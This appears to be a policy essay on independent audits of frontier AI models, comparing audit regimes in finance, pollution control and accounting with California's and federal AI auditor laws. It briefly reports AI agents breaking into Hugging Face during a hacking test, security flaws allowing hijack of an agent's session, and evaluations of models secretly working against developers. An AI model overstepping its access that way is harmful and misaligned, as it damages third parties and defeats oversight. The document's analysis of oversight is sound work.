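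Testers have been most useful when they looked for specific faults. In July 2025, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, the American institute found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute versions of the model with fewer restrictions and details of how its safeguards against biological misuse worked. The institute then sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in those safeguards. OpenAI's own teams had presumably looked for the same kinds of fault and missed these.

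The US government now reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it has not published the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release it. Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend than keeping particular test tasks secret, because without the rules a reader can't tell whether officials completed a review by testing the model for a month or by only skimming its system card.

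The largest trial of compulsory audits in a related field is under the EU's Digital Services Act. Since August 2023 the act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor is entitled to see all relevant data, enter the company's premises and have her questions answered, and she must provide reasonable assurance. For each duty, her conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform has a month to respond to her recommendations and must later publish both the audit and its response.

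The first group had nineteen services, and most of their first reports came out in late November 2024. Accounting and consulting firms such as EY, KPMG, Deloitte and FTI Consulting did most of the audits. Several reports recorded breaches, even though the platforms were paying the auditors. However, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which were often the duties the public cared about most. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, in a case it had opened in December 2023, before the first audits were finished.

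The act also requires auditors to judge adequacy, which Illinois avoided. Platforms must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, so checking compliance means judging whether the measures are good enough. A state could do the same for AI by requiring safety frameworks to be effective, but auditors would then need to know what an effective framework looks like. An accounting firm is better prepared to check that a platform answered complaints on time than to decide whether its algorithm harms teenagers.

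### Box-ticking, false comfort and the cost to small companies

Critics of compulsory audits expect companies to do the minimum. Once the law defines an acceptable audit, a developer has little reason to pay for a better one, and the auditor has little reason to check more than the law requires. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and it advises companies to review the role of legal privilege before the first audit. A company worried about these risks will prefer a narrow audit with few written findings.

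Brundage and colleagues list preventing a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges. They want auditors to choose their own metrics and widen the scope when something looks wrong, so that an auditor who saw the score still rising at 10 million tokens could insist on testing at 100 million. They also want governments to reward stronger audits through procurement rules, and insurers to do so through clearer terms of cover. Even a minimal compliance audit would give outsiders new information about several large developers, which now publish nothing about how they elicit their models' abilities.

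The objection about false confidence is harder to answer. Customers and officials may relax after a clean report, even if the auditor only confirmed that the company had followed a weak framework. In the calculation above, a reader who mistakes the weak audit for the strong one will think the claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false when the chance is really 15 per cent. If she then drops precautions she would otherwise have taken, the audit has made her less safe.

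Auditors can reduce this risk by printing the question, the assurance level and the expiry conditions beside the verdict. For the invented developer, the headline finding might read: "The company followed its framework. We did not assess whether the 50 per cent threshold is low enough, and we did not test the model ourselves." Some readers will still notice only that the company passed. But without an audit, the company would still make its claim, and those readers would have even less reason to doubt it.

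A third complaint is that audits protect the biggest companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue from a company just above the Illinois limit of $500 million, and 0.04 per cent from one with $5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's lower limit, three annual audits would take 12 per cent of $50 million in revenue, but a company in that tier has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same three years, and the audits would add at most 0.6 per cent to that. Start-ups below these limits would not need an audit, although a customer or an insurer might still ask for one.

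Unpublished rules may be especially hard on small companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies discussed the federal review of frontier models. A rival that wasn't at the meeting has to prepare for a review whose criteria it hasn't seen. A published audit standard would at least let it estimate the cost of compliance in advance.

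## What makes an assessor independent

An outside assessor may see everything she asks for and still go easy on a company she relies on. Her independence depends on who chooses her, who pays her, who controls her access to the evidence, and who decides what she can publish. The developer may do all four even if the assessor's organisation has its own offices, staff and board, and owns no shares in the developer.

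Suppose the invented developer hires an outside firm to check its score of 42 per cent. The developer chooses the firm, pays the fee, gives the testers two weeks and 10 million tokens per attempt, and can remove confidential information from the report. The testers may suspect that a larger token budget would raise the score above 50 per cent, but they can't prove it without more tokens. If they find a method that works with fewer tokens, the developer can call the method confidential. If they publish a bad result anyway, the developer can hire someone else next year.

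Suppose a second contract would bring the firm $1 million in profit, and the firm has a 90 per cent chance of winning it after a favourable report and a 50 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. The unfavourable report then costs the firm $400,000 in expected profit. If an outside body chose next year's assessor at random from five qualified firms, this firm's chance would be 20 per cent whatever it reported, so an unfavourable report would not reduce its expected profit.

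### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issue the bonds. These issuers also chose which agencies to use. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could show it to several agencies, compare their preliminary opinions and pay only for the rating it used. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it gave its top grade in 2006.

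Conflicts of interest don't explain all of this, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake an honest rater could have made. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that point to bias as well. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

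A developer can get a favourable assessment by shopping around, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an AI model is above its threshold, and each qualified assessor has a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that it is below. A developer that can get preliminary opinions from three assessors before choosing which to hire has a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^3) of finding at least one favourable opinion.

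Under a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the bond-rating agencies, issuers had to pay for ratings up front. An agency then had less to lose from an unwelcome opinion, but issuers still chose and paid their raters. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the agencies' mistakes.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

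Researchers have tested a different arrangement on factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

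Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these apparently strict safeguards, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit and the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

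Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board to test another system during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants on the usual system and randomly moved the other 233 to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
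2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 per cent of the readings again, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

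Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants on the usual system. Their auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke. In the re-checks, 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones.

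Under the changed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. They still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks, so they were not fully honest. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better firms can't explain the improvement.

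Average pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. An accurate report put them at the greatest risk, because the Board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits.

The experiment shows only that the changes worked as a package. Every plant in the changed system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and the comparison of false reports comes from the second year, when auditors were also paid for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but it isn't experimental. They also argue that each part needs the others. They say re-checks alone would do little if lenient auditors still won more business, and random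 assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the work. That reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment can't show that a central fund alone would make AI assessors more honest.

Gujarat also had advantages that AI lacks. A second team could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. An AI assessor's score on 150 tasks can be re-checked in much the same way, but no second measurement can show whether a 50 per cent threshold is low enough, so nobody could pay assessors for accuracy on that question. The Board could also cut off a polluter's electricity, and 42 audit firms took part in the first year, which was enough to draw from at random.

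### Contracts, short visits and the next invitation

Contracts in AI can let the developer control publication even when the assessor controls her conclusions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies often ask for this term from firms they work with, but an AI developer's trade secrets can also be evidence of danger. If an assessor raised the invented model's score to 60 per cent with the developer's private scaffold, the most important part of her evidence would be confidential.

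Time is also short. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned a visit of two days but needed six, spread over three visits, and a more complete set of transcripts reached them only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.)

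OpenAI removed non-public information from the team's report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. The assessors' own account of this influence is stronger evidence of dependence than an outsider's suspicion.

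Others seem to feel the same pressure. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they are cautious with the companies because they hope to be invited back.

### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of programme and "employee-like access".

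Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on how embedding should work. Its signatories, who included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out five minimum conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026):

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, give them other significant business, or make rewards depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control.
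2. **Variety.** Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and limited to a few purposes, such as security and trade secrets.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not punish unflattering conclusions with lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
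5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

These conditions deal well with access and publication, but they let the developer choose its evaluators and pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants another contract could meet every rule on conflicts of interest and still have a reason to be lenient.

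Some criticism concerns the evaluators themselves. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that staff and board members move between the Forum's twelve members and the AI companies. Page Hedley, who leads the evaluation group Guidelight and signed the letter, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Many of the groups also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have made preventing AI catastrophe one of their main causes. These ties could be sources of bias, but they don't show that any report was biased. They may also favor different conclusions, since a former employer might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears catastrophe might find an alarming one more persuasive.

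### What the companies have done since

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position, at least with some evaluators.

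Anthropic said that this account did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. This makes some sense while a new evaluator learns how the company's systems work, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of no editorial control. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

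On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from OpenAI.

| Assessor | Main task | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) | METR sets its priorities within the access agreed, which is narrower than it had proposed |
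| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will judge the scope and quality of the company's tests and report to the public as well as to OpenAI. This is much more than most outside testers have had. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes.

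The assessors' access is still much less than an employee would have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, observed that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees it hasn't pre-approved.

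Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

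Suppose an engineer at the invented developer told an assessor that her manager had refused to pay for a larger test. Under terms like Apollo's, the developer could decline to confirm this. Unless the assessor found the email recording the manager's refusal, her readers would learn that something was missing but not what. The assessor's right to disclose that the developer declined is still valuable, because staying silent then makes the company look bad.

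Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge. The published terms support him on both points. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment. According to a report in The Information that he cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A potential buyer has some influence over an assessor even without owning it, because a sale could make the assessor's owners rich.

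### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | The assessor cannot gain from the developer's success through shares or other business | Choice, fee, access and publication |
| Cooling-off period | Staff cannot move directly between the assessor and the developer | The same |
| Pooled funding | The developer no longer pays the assessor directly | Choice, unless the fund assigns assessors, as well as access and publication |
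| Several assessors with equal access | One assessor's omission may appear in another's report | The fee, and the access that all of them get |
| Government testing | Officials choose and pay the testers | Access, where testing is voluntary |
| Embedding | The assessor sees more | Everything else, unless the contract prevents it |

Bans on financial ties and cooling-off periods are the easiest to put into practice, especially where a state registers auditors and can remove those who break the rules, but their value depends on the details. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, assesses the company and, while doing so, is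 offered a chance to return at four times his salary. A stricter rule could ban the offer and count the sister's shares, but it would do nothing about an evaluator who merely hoped to be invited again.

A cooling-off period of several years could also exclude much of the available expertise, because many people who know how to test the most capable models learned it at an AI company. A short ban on assessing a former employer, combined with a longer ban on accepting a job from a company after assessing it, would exclude fewer experts and still address the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example.

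Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for assessments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But if developers could still pick their assessors, lenient assessors would still get more work. The fund would therefore also need to assign assessors, as in the Gujarat system. It would also need a secure source of money, such as a compulsory levy, because developers that contribute voluntarily could threaten to stop.

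Having several assessors is most useful when they examine the same question. OpenAI has four, but they mostly do different tasks under different terms, so one assessor's report can do little to expose a mistake in another's. The Forum's signatories want companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements. Those disagreements would be of little use unless at least two evaluators tested the same claim with equal access.

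Government testers don't need fees from developers, though they may need developers' cooperation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But governments can change what they want tested. In 2025 the US government refocused its testing centre on national security, including possible backdoors in AI systems from rival countries. An institute that is independent of AI companies can therefore still neglect risks that its government doesn't prioritise.

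### Deep access, security and distance

AI companies have good reason to worry about what outsiders can see, because a thief who copied a leading model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists to discuss this problem, and wrote a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project. The table below applies the report's three levels of access to the 150 tasks.

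| Access | What the assessor gets | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documents | Whether it solves 63 tasks when she runs them again |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, more documentation and the ability to train the model further | Whether extra training raises the score |
| White-box | The weights, the training data and the company's internal findings | Whether the developer trained the model on the tasks or left out a worse result |

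The report's Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity for each pairing of a type of access with one of seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Permission to read the weights creates a risk of theft, for example, and permission to change them creates a risk of manipulation. The risks call for different precautions, so a developer can let an assessor inspect the weights on a secure machine without letting her copy or alter them.

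A shared matrix could also help assessors. A developer that now refuses access "for security reasons" would have to identify the risk and explain why a precaution such as a time limit or a supervised room wouldn't deal with it. This matters most for audits at the higher assurance levels, which depend on more access to the company.

Standard security rules work poorly for some audits. Hurel and colleagues recommend principles such as need-to-know, under which people see only what their task requires. But an assessor looking for a problem nobody has noticed can't say in advance which files she needs. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Limiting assessors to a list of approved employees makes such discoveries less likely.

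Some precautions also make the assessor more dependent. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An engineer might not tell evaluators about her manager's refusal if a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can serve only one developer at a time has no other client if that developer ends the contract.

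Technology can remove part of the conflict. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini inside secure hardware of the kind described earlier. Google couldn't see AVERI's questions, and AVERI couldn't see Google's weights, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This let Google protect its model without limiting what AVERI said in public. AVERI graded the answers itself, but gave its report to Google in confidence and published no safety score.

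Hardware can't prevent an embedded assessor from growing close to the people she works beside. She may eat lunch with them for months and come to see a delayed release as they do. According to Duflo and colleagues, psychologists have argued that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can still improve auditors' reporting, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

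The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long placed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It employs the inspectors, decides where they work and limits how long they stay at one site. Plant operators pay much of the cost through compulsory fees, but they can't choose an inspector or dismiss one who finds a fault. A government that wanted AI inspectors on these terms would have to hire them itself and compete for them with the companies they would inspect.

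## Who checks the auditors

An assessor can be independent of a developer and still do poor work, and outsiders who can't judge an AI model will usually struggle to judge an audit of it. Suppose a developer receives two offers. One firm asks for $2 million and four months, and would test the model with 100 million tokens per attempt. The other asks for $300,000 and three weeks, and would only regrade answers the developer had already collected. If both reports are called "independent audit", few customers will know the difference, and the developer will get nearly as much credit for the cheaper one. Careful firms will then lose business to quick ones, even if every firm is honest.

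Governments have several ways to deal with this.

| Check on the auditor | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Who the auditor is, and where to complain | California's AB 1405 |
| Accreditation | A recognised body has compared the auditor's competence with a standard | Outside assessors in the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme |
| Licensing | The government has judged the auditor fit, and nobody may do the work without its permission | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
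| Inspection | An overseer has re-examined audits the firm has finished | The US board that oversees accounting firms |

A firm can register, or get accredited or licensed, before it has audited any AI company. Inspection is the only one of these checks that always examines finished audits, which makes it slow and expensive.

### California's register

California's registration law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without being on the register. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only tests what a model can do, such as one that raised the invented model's score from 42 to 60 per cent, probably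 wouldn't have to register.

According to Mondaq, an auditor registers by supplying its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a written operating procedure that refers to published standards. None of these requirements tests the auditor's competence.

The duties that follow registration are more demanding. An auditor must keep every report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. If someone discovered in year six that the invented model had been able to solve 60 per cent of the tasks all along, investigators could still read the records of the audit. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and include a signed statement that the audit complied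 with the law.

The rule on job offers weakened as the bill progressed. Earlier versions barred auditors from accepting a job at the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final law bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who begins talks the day after signing seems to be within the rules.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But a developer is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, and outsiders seldom see enough to suspect one. The law exempts certified accountants in good standing from some of its reporting and independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

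The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, Citizen Portal reported, because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for audits, but its objection is serious because auditors must display their registration number on all their advertising, and some customers will take the number for a mark of approval. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) relayed the agency's estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a July 2025 version of the bill.

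### Designated verifiers

California's second law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier above the register. The agency can designate an auditor as an IVO if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires an applicant to submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency check the application. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance.

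An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. When the agency decides whether to suspend or drop an IVO, it must consider departures from standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The list doesn't include the failure of a model that the IVO approved. The agency might treat such a failure as evidence of incompetence, but the law doesn't require it to.

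No developer has to hire an IVO, but the law offers a small inducement. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Read literally, the clause covers the fact that an audit took place, whatever it found. An audit that recorded a rising score at 10 million tokens could hurt the hypothetical developer in court, because it would prove that the company knew about the rise.

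An earlier draft of the law could have protected developers from liability for certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a later draft that would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards, and advanced ones for developers that wanted to exceed the minimum. The final law includes neither the commission nor the liability protection.

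### The executive order and its experts

Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom moved their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) tells the agency to publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to have the register ready by 1 December 2027, though the ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029. The order also asked the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on whether the state could usefully:

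- make large developers host IVOs on site for periodic audits;
- have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works;
- widen the definition of the incidents that developers must report.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes making California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set the baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Giving regulators unredacted findings would fix a weakness in the Illinois audit, where the developer can redact even the copy it sends to the state.

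CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, and that it should consider assigning auditors itself. Another recommendation, to fund public computing with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, is less well designed because it would make a thorough audit even more expensive compared with a quick one.

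The recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A federal licence and how to lose it

The federal FRONTIER Act already contains a full licensing scheme. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill as introduced in July 2026, an applicant would submit a plan that sets out:

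1. the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
2. how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
3. how its methods would keep up with changes in the technology;
4. its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone involved.

The Under Secretary for AI Security could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable levels of risk. No current method can literally ensure this, so the Under Secretary would have to interpret the phrase generously or grant no licences.

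The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, its independence had been compromised, technology had made its methods obsolete, or it had seriously departed from its plan or neglected its legal duties. Unlike California's law, the bill also makes the failure of a verified model a ground for revocation. In that case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the model failed because the developer didn't make the correction.

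Suppose an IVO approves the invented developer's safeguards, and the model later solves 60 per cent of the tasks and turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. The IVO keeps its licence if it had reported that the score was still rising and recommended adequate safeguards that the developer never added. It loses the licence if it hadn't noticed the rise. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

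The rule may discourage an IVO's staff from rechecking their work. An IVO that discovers its own mistake must file a correction within seven days, and if the mistake came from its methods, it could lose its licence as a result. A lighter penalty for IVOs that promptly report their own errors would reduce this problem.

A licensed IVO would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably unavoidable, since no small research group could insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster. But the section on IVOs sets fines only for developers, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

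Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the reworked bill would override only state laws weaker than itself, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. They mention no change to IVO licensing. If states could keep stricter laws, California could still assign auditors even if the federal scheme let developers choose.

### How accounting inspects its auditors

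American accounting firms used to review each other. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. That July, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC appoints the board's five members. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through compulsory fees, so an accounting firm that dislikes a finding can't cut off the board's funding.

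The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors select some audits at random and others because they look risky. They read the auditor's working papers, question the team and usually concentrate on the hardest parts of the audit.

Their results show that even a mature profession can do unreliable work. In 2021 the board's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 34 per cent of the audits they inspected. The share was 40 per cent in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 39 in 2024. The four largest US firms did better, with 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 in 2024. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But these firms had detailed standards and knew they might be inspected, while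 AI auditors have no such standards or inspections.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that had refused to admit inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the theory that auditors are stricter when someone may check their work.

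Fines have varied widely. EY paid the SEC $100 million in 2022 because staff had cheated on ethics exams and the firm had withheld evidence of it. In 2024 the board imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm, also over exam cheating. That year BF Borgers, a small firm with hundreds of listed clients, and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million and accept permanent bans after the SEC accused them of faking compliance with auditing standards. The auditor of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $745,000 over its work there.

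Inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG hired people from the board who obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and KPMG staff then went back over the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle this and a separate exam scandal.

Neither California's laws nor the federal bill as introduced appears to require regular inspections of finished AI audits. The bill comes closest because it would let the Under Secretary order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

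### For and against private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy regulatory services from private firms that it licenses, which would compete to find better methods. Hadfield was later one of the four experts behind Newsom's recommendations, which use much of this design.

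Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, promotes a voluntary version that gives participating developers some protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* names Fathom as the bill's source. Freedman argues that separating technical judgements from political ones would "insulate the facts" from coercive choices.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that this market would fail. He replies to Freedman that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. His main objection is that IVOs will do the minimum the government requires and otherwise compete on speed and cost, as the credit-rating agencies did.

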